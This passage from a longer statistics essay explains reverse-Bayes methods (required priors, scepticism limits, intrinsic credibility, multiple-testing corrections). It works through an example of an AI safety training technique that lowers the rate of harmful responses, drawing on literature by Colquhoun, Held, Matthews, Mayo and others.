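where the 2 is there for the same reason as in Colquhoun's calculation. The running example has z = 2.57, so BF₀₁ is 0.073 and the required prior for a 5% risk is 0.58. The weakness is that nobody predicts an effect exactly. A researcher who claims to have expected precisely the observed halving is like someone who draws the target around the arrow.

A more realistic assumption is that the effect of a working technique comes from a bell curve centred on zero, so that small effects are more probable than large ones and the technique may also do harm. The most favourable width for this curve gives

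BF₀₁ = √e × z × exp(−z²/2)

whenever z is above 1. In the running example BF₀₁ is 0.155 and the required prior is 0.75. The most favourable curve puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios within a factor of 3.6 of no effect in either direction, which seems a reasonable range for techniques of this kind.

The last version needs only the p-value:

BF₀₁ = −e × p × ln p, for p below 1/e, or about 0.37.

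Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, derived the formula by treating the p-value as the data. If there is no effect, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally probable, so the probability density curve is flat with height 1. If there is an effect, small p-values are more probable than large ones. A convenient family of falling curves has height ξ × p^(ξ−1), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and smaller values give a steeper fall. For an observed p, the height is greatest when ξ = −1/ln p, where it equals 1/(−e × p × ln p). Dividing the no-effect curve's height of 1 by this maximum gives the formula. In the running example, BF₀₁ is 0.126 and the required prior is 0.71.

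Held and colleagues describe this last formula as a general bound for priors that are symmetrical and have a single peak at zero. Colquhoun describes it more broadly, as the strongest evidence against the null that any prior distribution can generate. That can't be right, because the simple alternative generates stronger evidence from the same data.

The table compares required priors for a 5% risk.

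| p-value | Colquhoun's fixed alternative | Simple alternative | −e × p × ln p | Bell curve centred on zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Colquhoun's figures for 0.01 and 0.005 fall just below the supposed minimum because he uses the t-distribution for small samples, whereas the simple-alternative formula assumes a normal distribution. The methods nearly agree at p = 0.05, where the evidence is weak under any assumption. They differ by a factor of two at 0.001, but many techniques might meet even the highest required prior there.

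For the messier versions of the running example, −e × p × ln p is the most convenient formula because it works with any valid p-value, including one from a t-test. When the 1,000 responses came from 50 prompts, with some overlap between repeated samples, the p-value was about 0.13 and the required prior is about 0.93. When the researchers compared three training runs per arm, the p-value was 0.036 and the required prior is 0.86. The headline result is the same in all three versions, a fall from 4% to 2%, but a reader who thought the technique had a three-in-four chance of working could accept only the original at a 5% risk.

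The required prior depends just as much on the acceptable risk. With the original p-value and the same formula, a company that accepts a 50% risk needs a prior of 0.11, while one that accepts a 1% risk needs 0.93.

### Why these figures are lower bounds

The required prior odds are BF₀₁ multiplied by a fixed number, so the smallest BF₀₁ in a class of alternatives gives the smallest required prior. A minimum factor is therefore more useful for rejecting a claim than for accepting one. If a reader finds 0.75 implausibly high for a technique, switching to another bell curve centred on zero will not make the result believable. But finding 0.75 acceptable is not enough to accept the result, because the prior it needs may be higher.

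The bound also holds only within its class. A researcher who was certain beforehand that the technique would reduce harm by exactly the observed amount could drop the factor of 2 from the simple alternative. The required prior in the running example would then fall to 0.41. For most changes in training, however, it is hard to justify ignoring the possibility that the technique makes the model worse.

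The size of the study mainly determines how far the actual probability of no effect lies above the bound. *A nomogram for P values* (Held, 2010) reproduces calculations by Hooper showing that this probability is quite close to the bound from bell-curve priors when a study's power is roughly 40 to 95%. The gap becomes large only for very small and very large studies.

Very large studies are uncommon in medicine, but a language model can answer 100,000 prompts in an afternoon. Suppose harmful responses fall from 4,000 in 100,000 to 3,777 in 100,000. The p-value is about 0.010, as before, so all three minimum factors are unchanged. But if the effects of working techniques follow the bell curve that best fit the smaller study, BF₀₁ is now about 1. The data are no more probable with a real effect than without one, because most real effects would have shown up much more clearly in so large a study.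 The required prior for a 5% risk is then 0.95, so the reader must already be as sure before seeing the result as they want to be afterwards. For evaluations this large, readers should use a realistic range of effects instead of a minimum factor.

Held's paper also includes a *nomogram*, a chart for doing the calculation without a computer. It has three vertical scales, for the prior probability of no effect, the p-value and the resulting minimum probability of no effect. A ruler laid across any two gives the third. Held applies it to a British trial of a new radiotherapy schedule for lung cancer, which had a p-value of 0.003. Before the trial, 11 clinicians had put the chance of no survival benefit at 10%, so their prior probability of a benefit was 0.9. By the −e × p × ln p formula, a 5% false positive risk requires a prior of at least 0.47. The minimum false positive risk was about 0.5%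 for the clinicians and 30% for a sceptic who had given the treatment a one-in-ten chance of a benefit.

### The exact p-value or every smaller one

All these calculations use the exact p-value. Many authors instead count every p-value at or below the observed one, which can change the answer more than the choice of Bayes factor. At p = 0.05 and a prior of 0.5, Colquhoun finds a false positive risk of 26% with the exact p-value and 6% with all smaller ones included. Including them raises the likelihood ratio from 2.76 to 15.6 (the power of 0.78 divided by 0.05) and lowers the prior required for a 5% risk from 0.87 to 0.55.

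The running example changes just as much. If the true effect equals the observed one, half of all repeated studies would produce a p-value at or below 0.010. The ratio is then about 0.5/0.010, or 50, which lowers the required prior from 0.58 to 0.28.

This disagreement affected a 2017 proposal by Benjamin and 71 co-authors to lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.005. They said that this would cut the false positive risk to 5% even if only one hypothesis in ten were true. Colquhoun calculates a risk of 24% for a result with p = 0.005 and a prior of 0.1. He says the figures differ because they also counted all results with smaller p-values.

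Sellke, Bayarri and Berger had taken Colquhoun's side of this argument years earlier. They called replacing "p = 0.049" with "p is below 0.05" "simply an egregious mistake", because it throws away what the study found. They also showed that a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 can favour a real effect by at most about 3.7 to 1. If there is no effect, 1% of studies give a p-value in that range. If there is an effect, the share depends on its size and the precision of the study, but it is at most about 3.7%.

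Colquhoun is right about how to read a single paper, but the figure from Benjamin et al. answers a reasonable question too. An editor who accepts every study with p below 0.005 will accept many with far smaller p-values, and needs to know how many of them all are false. Colquhoun says he does not try to estimate the error rate across science. A laboratory setting a threshold for dozens of internal safety experiments could use the broader calculation, but it should go back to the exact p-value before relying on any one of them.

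### Can a technique have exactly no effect?

The calculations so far assign a nonzero probability to the hypothesis that the technique has exactly zero effect on the rate of harmful responses. Statisticians call this hypothesis a *point null*. It looks odd for AI models, because any fine-tuning changes the model, and two different models will hardly ever have exactly the same rate.

*A more principled use of the p-value?* (Arandjelović, 2019) makes this objection about medicine. Colquhoun had argued that an effect can be exactly zero, since researchers can give both groups the same pill. Arandjelović answers that no two people can swallow the same pill, and that even supposedly identical pills vary in their contents. He finds no justification for a prior with a "spike" at zero. He also argues that with infinitely many possible effect sizes, no single one can have nonzero probability, so a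 false positive risk of 26% makes no sense. He would rather ask how probable it is that the effect is at least as large as some useful amount.

In *A response to critiques*, Colquhoun calls the point about pills semantic pedantry. His more substantial reply is that the likelihood ratio only compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, so using it doesn't mean asserting that an effect is exactly zero. A small ratio means the evidence for an effect is weak. He adds that a narrow band around zero gives much the same results as a single point.

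Arandjelović's claim about infinitely many effect sizes is too strong. It holds if the prior is a smooth curve, but probability theory also allows a prior that puts a lump of probability on one value and spreads the rest smoothly. Whether the lump is sensible depends on the subject. His preferred question is a good one for a company deciding what to deploy, but answering it requires a prior over effect sizes, so the disagreement about priors remains.

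Colquhoun's reply about the narrow band is stronger, but it has a limit that matters a great deal for AI. Sellke and colleagues accept that a drug will probably have some effect, however tiny, and treat the point null as an approximation to "negligible effect". According to Berger and Delampady, whom they cite, the approximation is good if the negligible band extends no more than a quarter of a standard error either side of zero. In the running example the standard error of the difference is 0.76 percentage points, so the point null can stand for any change smaller than about 0.2 points, such as a fall from 4% to 3.9%, which few people would count as evidence that a technique is effective.

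With 100,000 responses from each model, the standard error is a tenth as large, and the point null covers only changes of up to 0.02 points. A fall from 4% to 3.8%, which could be treated as no change in the smaller study, would be significant more often than not. This is why Sellke and colleagues warn that huge samples need a different analysis. The reader could define the null hypothesis as a band of effects too small to matter and calculate BF₀₁ for that band.

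The objection about fine-tuning is also somewhat weaker when the claim is about a technique rather than two particular models. The standard error should then include the differences between training runs, and the null hypothesis is that the technique makes no difference on average across runs, which could easily be true to within a fraction of a percentage point. This null is more believable still if the control models receive the same amount of training on neutral data, since that is the nearest equivalent of a placebo. If the control is the untouched original model, almost any extra training might shift the rate, so rejecting the point null provides little evidence about the technique.

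Some statisticians accept the point null but object to the probability people give it. Casella and R. L. Berger argued in 1987 that 50% is far too high, because researchers don't run experiments that they expect to fail half the time. They doubted that most researchers would put even 10% on the null. Colquhoun replies that most bright ideas turn out to be wrong. With the theorem reversed, someone who agrees with Casella and Berger has to state a prior above 0.9 for a real effect, which meets every requirement in Colquhoun's table for a 5% false positive risk.

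In *The pathetic P-value*, Senn (2015) attributes the whole gap between p-values and false positive risks to a choice between two Bayesian traditions. In the older one, which he associates with Laplace and Student, the question is whether an effect is positive or negative, and zero is treated like any other value. The other, from Harold Jeffreys, puts a lump of probability on an effect of exactly zero. In the running example, the older approach gives only about a 0.5% chance that the technique makes things worse, if all effect sizes are equally probable beforehand. With a lump of 50% on zero, the minimum false positive risk is between 7% and 13%, depending on the class of alternative. Senn thinks it disingenuous to blame p-values for a difference between Bayesian approaches.

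He is right about where the difference comes from, but the two approaches also answer different questions. The 0.5% applies when someone is sure that the technique has an effect and wants to know its direction. For a new safety technique, the usual worry is that it has no worthwhile effect, and the older approach gives no special weight to that outcome. A lump of prior probability on zero, read as a band of negligible effects, seems to describe that worry better.

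### The error statisticians' objections

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, rejects the exercise more thoroughly. Her school, *error statistics*, judges a claim by the severity of its tests, meaning how likely they were to expose the claim if it were false. In *The "P-values overstate the evidence against the null" fallacy* (Mayo, 2017), she argues that p-values look exaggerated only to people who already measure evidence by Bayesian probabilities. Her favourite example, from Berger and Sellke, assigns a 50% prior probability to exactly zero effect. With a sample of 1,000 and a p-value of 0.05, that probability rises to 82%. She finds it absurd for a significant result to count in favour of the null.

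It looks less absurd given the size of the effect. In a sample this large, a p-value of 0.05 means the observed effect is tiny, as with the 223 fewer harmful responses in 100,000. Mayo would deal with this by stating which effect sizes the data support and which they don't. On that point, the two camps would give a reader similar practical advice.

She quotes Senn, who says that people who move from p-values to posterior probabilities but keep the 5% figure are like doctors who switch from dosing children by age to dosing them by weight, but use the same number of kilograms as they had used for years. This is a fair criticism of most published tables, including Colquhoun's. Choosing the risk based on costs avoids the problem.

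Mayo (2016), in *TragiComedy hour*, also objects to treating a hypothesis like a ball drawn from an urn. Even if half of the null hypotheses in some collection are true, she argues, it doesn't follow that a particular one has a 50% probability of being true. Nobody draws hypotheses at random, and people can get the percentage they want by changing how they describe the urn. The objection applies most directly to forward calculations, which start from an assumed prior. Computing a required prior takes no assumption about the urn. But the reader must eventually compare the required prior with something, and a reader who uses the success rate of earlier techniques must still decide which techniques to count.

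Her deeper complaint is that a high prior can make up for a bad test. In a field where nearly every effect is real, most positive results will be true however sloppy the studies are, and researchers who pick safe questions will look more reliable than those who pick hard ones. Her counterexample is Stanley Prusiner, who won a Nobel Prize for work on infectious proteins that many biologists had considered impossible. She wants to be able to say, "it's plausible, but that's a lousy test of it", as quoted in *Retract p < 0.005 and propose using JASP, instead*. Mayo and Morey (2017), in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, conclude that false discovery rates are irrelevant to evaluating statistical tests.

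This seems right about tests but wrong about decisions. The formula takes the p-value as given, so it can't be used to detect a biased grader or prompts that were too easy, and a reader who is already 95% sure that a technique works learns little from it. But a company deciding whether to use the technique still needs some idea of how likely the technique is to be useless. A low prior raises the standard of evidence, to a p-value of 0.00045 in Colquhoun's example with a prior of 0.1, but it doesn't rule out surprising discoveries.

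Mayo invents a dispute about toxic fish in which inspectors report that toxin levels in a lake are above the permitted limit, with p-values such as 0.02. A critic replies that the evidence isn't strong enough because he gave "no concern" a prior probability of 50%. This kind of reasoning protects people from useless safety techniques, but a developer could also use it to dismiss evidence that its model is dangerous.

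The acceptable false positive risk depends on how much acting on a real danger gains and how much acting on a false alarm loses. Suppose a study finds with p = 0.02 that a model has become more deceptive, and the gain would be nine times the loss. The acceptable risk is then 90%. By the −e × p × ln p formula, BF₀₁ is 0.21, so the required prior odds are 0.21/9 and the required prior is about 2%. At an acceptable risk of 5%, the same p-value would require a prior of 80%.

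## Computing the prior effect sizes a result requires

Readers who, like Arandjelović, think an effect is never exactly zero can't give "no effect" a probability, so a required prior is of little use to them. Matthews' *Analysis of Credibility* avoids this problem by producing an effect size instead of a probability.

### The sceptical prior and its limit

Matthews' sceptical prior is a bell curve centred on zero. It represents someone who thinks a technique most likely does nothing, but might do some good or some harm. A sceptic with a narrow enough curve can dismiss any result, so Matthews looks for the widest curve that still lets the sceptic dismiss the result in question.

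Write θ̂ for the study's estimate, σ for its standard error and τ for the standard deviation of the sceptic's curve. Bayes' theorem combines two bell curves by weighting each according to its *precision*, which is 1 divided by its variance:

posterior precision = 1/σ² + 1/τ²

posterior mean = (θ̂/σ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²).

The sceptic's curve pulls the estimate towards zero, and a narrower curve pulls harder. The result stops being credible at the 95% level when the posterior interval touches zero, which happens when the posterior mean equals 1.96 posterior standard deviations. Solving for τ² gives

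τ² = σ² / (z²/1.96² − 1),

where z is θ̂/σ, as before. If z is below 1.96, no such curve exists, because the result wasn't significant in the first place.

The central 95% of the sceptic's curve runs from −1.96τ to +1.96τ, and Matthews calls 1.96τ the *scepticism limit*, or SL. A reader can calculate it directly from L and U, the lower and upper limits of a published 95% interval:

SL = (U − L)² / (4√(UL)).

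For odds ratios, L and U are the logarithms of the published limits, and exponentiating SL gives an odds ratio. In the running example, the limits of 1.18 and 3.52 have logarithms of 0.170 and 1.258, so SL is 1.088² / (4 × √(1.258 × 0.170)), or 0.64, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.90.

The result is therefore credible only if earlier evidence supports cutting the odds of harm by more than about 47%, a fall from 4% to about 2.1%. The study found a cut of 51%. A reader who thinks techniques of this kind rarely cut the odds by more than a third has no reason to be convinced. A sceptic whose prior is exactly at the limit would end up with an estimated odds ratio of 1.51 and an interval from 1.00 to 2.29.

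### The same p-value with different limits

Matthews illustrates the method with two invented trials, both with p = 0.001 and a response rate of 20% among the controls. The small trial has 100 patients and a response rate of 52% with treatment, an odds ratio of 4.33. The large one has 1,000 patients and a rate of 29%, an odds ratio of 1.63. The scepticism limit is an odds ratio of 2.0 for the small trial and 1.24 for the large one. Many treatments might plausibly exceed 1.24, but far fewer would exceed 2.0, so the large trial is easier to believe despite its smaller estimated effect.

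A larger study doesn't always have the lower limit. *Moving Towards the Post p < 0.05 Era via the Analysis of Credibility* (Matthews, 2019) discusses two trials that measured the adverse effects of the antidepressant reboxetine. The trial with 510 patients found an odds ratio of 1.73 and has a limit of 2.4. The trial with 210 patients found an odds ratio of 4.30 and has a limit of 1.8, because its interval, though wider, lies much further from no effect.

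On the log scale, the ratio of the limit to the estimate depends only on z, and so only on the p-value. The limit is a little under half the estimate when p is 0.001 and about 90% of it in the running example. In the heart-attack trial of anistreplase, where p was 0.04, the limit is more than three times the estimate. The ratio grows without bound as p approaches 0.05.

### Comparing the limit with earlier evidence

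When an earlier study or meta-analysis reports a 95% interval, Matthews requires its lower limit to exceed the scepticism limit. He calls this rule conservative and accepts that a result failing it may still prove credible in a full Bayesian analysis.

This requirement is very conservative. Suppose an earlier study had found exactly the same result as the running example, a fall from 40 in 1,000 to 20 in 1,000. Its interval would start at 1.18, below the required 1.90, so it would not count as sufficient support, even though pooling the two studies gives a p-value of about 0.0003.

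*p-Values for Credibility* (Held, 2017) examines a trial of corticosteroids for sore throats in which treated patients were 1.31 times as likely to be free of pain after 48 hours (p = 0.034). The scepticism limit for this result is a relative risk of 1.83. Three earlier trials gave a combined estimate of 1.63, with an interval from 1.31 to 2.02. The new result is not credible under Matthews' rule, even in a lenient version that uses the earlier estimate instead of its lower limit, because 1.63 is below 1.83.

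Held finds a yes-or-no verdict too simplistic. He also points out that the lenient rule could count an earlier study as support even when that study was too imprecise to be significant itself. He instead proposes a p-value for the conflict between the sceptic's curve and the earlier evidence, which allows for the uncertainty in both studies. For the sore-throat trial, this p-value is 0.062, which he regards as weak evidence of credibility.

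That still seems too harsh, because simply pooling the four trials gives a relative risk of about 1.48, with an interval from 1.26 to 1.75, which leaves little doubt that the treatment helps. Both procedures require the new trial and the earlier ones to provide separate evidence against the sceptic, which is more than most readers need. Readers who have good earlier data should combine them with the new result in the usual way. The scepticism limit is more useful to readers who have only a rough idea of what similar techniques achieve.

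A technique that fails the comparison may still be useful. Before the anistreplase trial, experience had suggested that early treatment might reduce deaths by 15 to 20%. Pocock and Spiegelhalter combined this knowledge with the trial's data and estimated a much smaller benefit than the halving of deaths the trial reported. A later meta-analysis found a benefit similar to their estimate.

### Intrinsic credibility

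Some techniques are so new that there is nothing to compare the scepticism limit with. Matthews proposes that a result for such a technique can be credible without prior evidence if its estimate lies beyond its own scepticism limit. A sceptic could then dismiss the finding only if they had already considered an effect of the observed size implausible. He calls this property *intrinsic credibility* and shows that it is equivalent to a p-value of 0.013 or less. The running example has it, because its odds ratio of 2.04 is above the limit of 1.90.

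Held (2019), in *The assessment of intrinsic credibility and a new argument for p < 0.005*, objects that this check ignores the uncertainty of the estimate. The sceptic's curve describes true effects, but a study's estimate also contains sampling error. Even if the sceptic were right, estimates would be more spread out than true effects, so Held compares the estimate with a wider curve whose variance is τ² + σ².

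In the running example, τ is 0.327 and σ is 0.278, so the wider curve has a standard deviation of 0.429. The sceptic should expect 95% of studies like this one to find an odds ratio between 1/2.32 and 2.32. The observed 2.04 is within that range, so the result fails Held's test.

The general requirement is a p-value of 0.0056 or less. The versions differ in their thresholds for (z/1.96)², which must be at least 1.62 for Matthews and at least 2 for Held. In the running example it is 1.72.

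Held also gives a shortcut that needs only the published interval. A result passes if the limit further from zero divided by the nearer one is less than 5.8. For odds ratios, the test uses the logarithms of the limits. The running example fails because 1.258/0.170 is 7.4. Without logarithms, the ratio would be 3.52/1.18, or 3.0, and the result would wrongly appear to pass.

Held's version makes more sense because it compares an estimate with the range of estimates the sceptic would expect. Neither version shows whether the sceptic was reasonable. Matthews warns against dismissing a result that fails, since outside support may still emerge.

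To avoid a fixed cut-off, Held defines a p-value for intrinsic credibility, calculated by dividing z by √2 and looking up the p-value as usual. For the running example this is 0.069. Subtracting half of it from 1 gives the probability that an identical second study would find an effect in the same direction, here about 97%. This figure is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes that all effect sizes were equally probable beforehand, with no extra probability on zero, and because a useless technique would reproduce the direction half the time anyway.

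Held tested the idea on 99 psychology experiments that other researchers had repeated. Depending on the significance level, 32% to 47% of the originally significant results were significant again, compared with 43% to 75% of the intrinsically credible ones. But intrinsic credibility depends only on the p-value, so these figures mostly show that results with smaller p-values replicate more often, not that 0.0056 is a better threshold than, say, 0.004.

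A stronger test uses new data. In *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018), Held derives the sceptical prior from the original study and counts the finding as confirmed if a replication conflicts with that prior. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* (2024) uses this method to compare randomised trials with studies that try to reproduce their results from real-world data. For the running example, a replication of the same size would need an odds ratio of at least 2.32 to confirm the result at the 5% level, and even an enormous replication would need an odds ratio of about 1.90.

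### Restating the prior as an imaginary study

Few people have a feeling for the width of a bell curve on the log-odds scale. Held and colleagues, building on work by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, translate the sceptical prior into an earlier study that would carry the same weight. This imaginary study found no difference between its two arms, and its standard error was exactly τ. If a share R of the participants in each arm had the outcome, the number of outcomes per arm is

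m = 2 / (τ² × (1 − R)).

They apply this to RECOVERY, a trial of corticosteroids for patients hospitalised with COVID-19. Of the 324 treated patients in their data, 95 died, compared with 283 of 683 controls. The p-value was 0.0002, and the scepticism limit corresponds to a reduction of only about 16% in the odds of death. With τ at about 0.091 and an overall death rate of 37.5%, the imaginary study has 389 deaths among 1,037 patients in each arm. A sceptic would need the equivalent of a null trial with 2,074 patients, more than twice as many as in the RECOVERY data.

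The result in the running example is much more fragile. R is 3%, so m is about 19, and the imaginary study has 19 harmful responses out of about 640 from each model. A null study about two-thirds the size of the real one would therefore make the result no longer credible. If the researchers had run a pilot of that size, found no difference and left it out of their paper, a reader who learned of it should stop believing the published gain.

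Spreading the imaginary evidence over many small studies leads to the *fail-safe N*, the number of unpublished null studies it would take to make a meta-analysis non-significant. Held and colleagues show that the reverse-Bayes and fail-safe N methods can be equivalent. For seven trials of corticosteroids against COVID-19, including RECOVERY, both give 20 studies after rounding up. This number indicates how robust the combined estimate is, but not whether any such studies exist.

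### When a technique "did not work"

Matthews also reverses the argument for non-significant results. He imagines an advocate who believes that the technique has some benefit, but accepts an upper bound on its size. The advocate's prior is a bell curve whose 95% range starts at no effect and ends at the *advocacy limit*, or AL. The widest such curve that still gives a credible benefit after the new data has

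AL = −(U + L)(U − L)² / (2UL).

Suppose harmful responses had fallen only from 40 to 34 in 1,000. The p-value would be 0.48, and researchers might report that the technique did not work. The odds ratio is 1.18, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.89, and the advocacy limit is about 2.17. If an earlier study had found a benefit with an interval from 1.1 to 2.0, which lies between 1 and 2.17, the benefit would remain credible after combining the two, because the new study is too weak to overturn the earlier one. The advocacy limit is not itself evidence for the technique, since the earlier interval must already exclude no effect.

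Matthews describes a study that found an odds ratio of 0.75 for brain cancer among people taking statins, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.17. The researchers concluded that this conflicted with earlier studies that had found a protective effect. But the advocacy limit was 0.14, and two of the earlier studies they cited had intervals of 0.52 to 1.00 and 0.59 to 0.98, both within the range that limit permits.

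If the estimate points the wrong way, no advocacy limit exists in the hoped-for direction, and Matthews counts the non-significance as credible. He calls one such invented trial, with 100 patients and response rates of 18% and 20%, an example of compelling evidence against an effect. That overstates the evidence. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.32 to 2.39, so a safety technique with this result could still be halving the odds of harm.

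### What the method assumes

The formulas treat the estimate as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when there are few harmful responses. For a fall from 4 in 100 to 0 in 100, the usual formula for a difference in percentages gives a scepticism limit of 13 percentage points, even though a 4% rate can fall by at most 4 points. Bowyer and colleagues found error bars that were too narrow in small evaluations, and these also make scepticism limits too low. Held and colleagues suggest adjusting the counts or using an exact likelihood.

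Comparisons between a few training runs have a similar problem. When the researchers trained three models per arm, the t-test's interval for the gain ran from about 0.2 to 3.8 percentage points. The formula then gives a limit of about 3.6 points, but this is only a rough guide because the formula wasn't designed for t-tests. To believe that the technique works in general, a reader would need earlier evidence that it could remove nearly all harmful responses.

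The 95% level is also a convention, and the answer is sensitive to it. At the 90% level, the limit for the original running example falls from 1.90 to 1.46, which corresponds to a 32% cut in the odds of harm. At the 99% level there is no limit, because the result is not quite significant there. As with the false positive risk, it would be better to choose the level according to how serious a mistake would be.

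Held and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the posterior interval with a Bayes factor. The sceptic's prior is chosen to reduce the evidence to a set strength, such as 10 to 1 against no effect. For RECOVERY, this gives a range of odds ratios from 0.80 to 1.24, slightly wider than the 0.84 to 1.19 from the interval method. The running example has no such range at 10 to 1, because its minimum Bayes factor for priors of this kind corresponds to only about 6.5 to 1.

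Consonni and Egidi (2024), in *Assessing replication success via skeptical mixture priors*, worry that the sceptical prior in this version may conflict with the study it is meant to challenge. Their own prior puts some probability on exactly zero effect and spreads the rest over a bell curve, which can then be wider and more realistic. This raises a question about intrinsic credibility, because Matthews and Held treat such a conflict as a strength of the finding, whereas Consonni and Egidi treat it as a reason to choose a better sceptical prior.

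### When the two reversals disagree

The scepticism limit and the required prior can lead to opposite conclusions, especially for very large evaluations. The table compares the running example with the study of 100,000 responses per model. Its required priors are based on the bell curve of effects that best fits the smaller study.

| | 1,000 responses per model | 100,000 responses per model |
|---|---|---|
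| Harmful responses | 40 to 20 | 4,000 to 3,777 |
| p-value | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Cut in the odds of harm at the scepticism limit | 47% | 5% |
| Required prior for a 5% false positive risk | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The larger study is far easier to believe by the scepticism limit, because many techniques could plausibly cut harm by more than 5%, but much harder to believe by the required prior, because a working technique would probably have had a larger effect. The sceptical prior puts no special weight on zero, so the limit doesn't account for the possibility that the technique does nothing. The required prior is the better measure here for a reader who takes that possibility seriously.

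A weakness of the required prior is that it depends on the effects one expects from working techniques. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proves that for any significant result, a wide enough bell curve of expected effects turns evidence for an effect into evidence against one. In his example, with 50 observations and p = 0.046, the Bayes factor BF₀₁ is 0.83 if the curve has a standard deviation of 0.8, which favors an effect, and 1.47 if the standard deviation is 1.5, which favors no effect. For the evaluation with 100,000 responses, the evidence changes direction once the curve is so wide that its central 95% reaches odds ratios a factor of about 3.5 from no effect, which is a reasonable width for a safety technique. For the evaluation with 1,000 responses, the factor would have to be more than a million, so the paradox is not a concern there.

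The opposite disagreement can occur in small studies. A reader might be 90% sure that the new technique does something, but expect it to change the odds of harm by less than a fifth. The required prior of 0.75 suggests that she should accept the result in the running example, but the limit of 47% suggests otherwise.

*Bayes factors and posterior estimation* (2022) helps explain the conflict by showing that intervals and Bayes factors agree whenever they start from the same prior, including any lump of probability at zero. The figure of 0.75 is based on the assumption that working techniques often have large effects, which this reader doesn't believe. If she replaces that assumption with a bell curve that puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios within a factor of 1.22 of no effect, BF₀₁ rises to 0.73 and the required prior to 0.93. Her prior of 90% is then too low, and under both methods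 she should wait for more evidence.

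## Correcting for selection and bias

In both versions of the reversal, chance is the only alternative to a real effect, and AI researchers can easily rule out chance by collecting a larger sample. Suppose the researchers in the running example had collected 10,000 responses from each model and found the same rates, 4% and 2%. The estimate would be 8.1 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. By the −e × p × ln p formula, the prior required for a 5% false positive risk would fall from 0.71 to about one in a trillion. Averaging over a realistic range of effects gives nearly the same figure.

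Taken literally, this means that a reader who had given the technique a one-in-a-billion chance of working should now be convinced. Most readers would still have doubts, mainly because the researchers may have tried many techniques and published the best one, or the test may have missed harm that the retrained model still does. Collecting more responses makes luck a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out either of these.

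### The best of 20 variants

Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a training recipe and reports the most successful one, with p = 0.001. If none of the variants works and the comparisons are independent, the probability that at least one gives a p-value of 0.001 or less is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ = 0.0198.

The p-value for the best of 20 attempts is therefore about 0.02, which raises the required prior from 0.26 to 0.80. The table shows the same correction for other numbers of attempts and for the running example.

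| Attempts | p = 0.001 after correction | Required prior | Running example after correction | Required prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.010 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.58 | 0.050 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

If a 5% risk requires a prior of 0.95, the result provides no evidence. The scepticism limit for p = 0.001 is a little under half the estimate on the log scale, but it rises to 1.3 times the estimate if the reader widens the interval to match a p-value of 0.02.

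The corrected p-value applies to the hypothesis that none of the 20 variants works, so 0.80 is the required prior for at least one of them working. The actual prior for at least one working may well be higher than the prior for a single variant named in advance. If each variant independently had just under an 8% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 80%, and the result would meet the standard.

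But the company wants to use the winning variant, which may not work even if another one does. With a prior of just under 8% for the winner and its own p-value of 0.001, the false positive risk is at least 18%. To judge the winner, a reader should combine its uncorrected p-value with the prior for that variant alone. Using the corrected p-value with this low prior would correct twice for the number of variants tested. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*, warn against this double penalty in searches through thousands of genes, where the low prior for each gene already allows for the size of the search.

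The variants in a safety paper are rarely independent. If all 20 rest on one idea and would succeed or fail together, the prior that at least one works is no higher than the prior for a single variant. The other 19 results are then important evidence, because if they show no improvement, the best result was probably luck. Publishing all 20 results lets readers check this. Comparisons that share one control model are also correlated, which makes the correction somewhat too severe.

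Picking the winner also exaggerates the gain. If 20 useless variants all have a true harm rate of 4%, the best will show about 29 harmful responses in 1,000 on average, rather than the 40 its true rate implies. The easiest remedy is to test the winner again on new prompts. This second test makes only one comparison, so its p-value needs no correction for the earlier search.

The number of attempts can be hard to count, because researchers also choose among training checkpoints, prompt sets, automated judges and definitions of harm. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) argues that findings are more often true when everyone agrees on the outcome, such as death, than when researchers devise many scales. He also expects fewer true findings where analytical methods are still experimental and researchers report only the "best" results, and he gives artificial intelligence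 as an example.

### Attempts that nobody reported

Other teams may have tried the same technique and not published their results. Ioannidis gives a formula for how likely a finding is to be true when a reader knows only that at least one of *n* studies was significant. With 80% power and a 5% threshold, at least one of ten studies will almost certainly be significant if the technique works, but there is also a 40% chance of this if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 16 for a single study to 2.5. With a prior of 0.1, the false positive risk rises from 36% to 78%.

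Ioannidis concluded that findings are less likely to be true in "hot" fields with many competing teams. Goodman and Greenland call this a fallacy. They argue that a significant result is equally strong evidence however many other teams exist, and that any doubt comes from those teams' negative results. They are right arithmetically. If a reader could see ten studies, nine of which had found nothing, the combined evidence would be about 77,000 to 1 against an effect of the size the studies were designed to detect. Ioannidis (2007) replied to critics that his calculation describes fields in which secretive teams highlight only their positive results, and he agreed that many teams sharing all their data would make real progress. His formula is the better guide when an AI laboratory tests ten techniques and publishes results for only one.

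Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many non-significant results are missing from the published record. Replication Index, a website about the credibility of research, describes a method called *z-curve*, which fits a curve to the strengths of published significant results and extends it into the non-significant range. For social psychology, it estimates 3.29 missing non-significant results for every published significant one, so about 23% of all tests were significant. At most 17.6% of the significant results would then be false. For a journal of cognitive psychology, it estimates 1.63 missing results for every significant one, and at most 8.6% of the significant results would be false.

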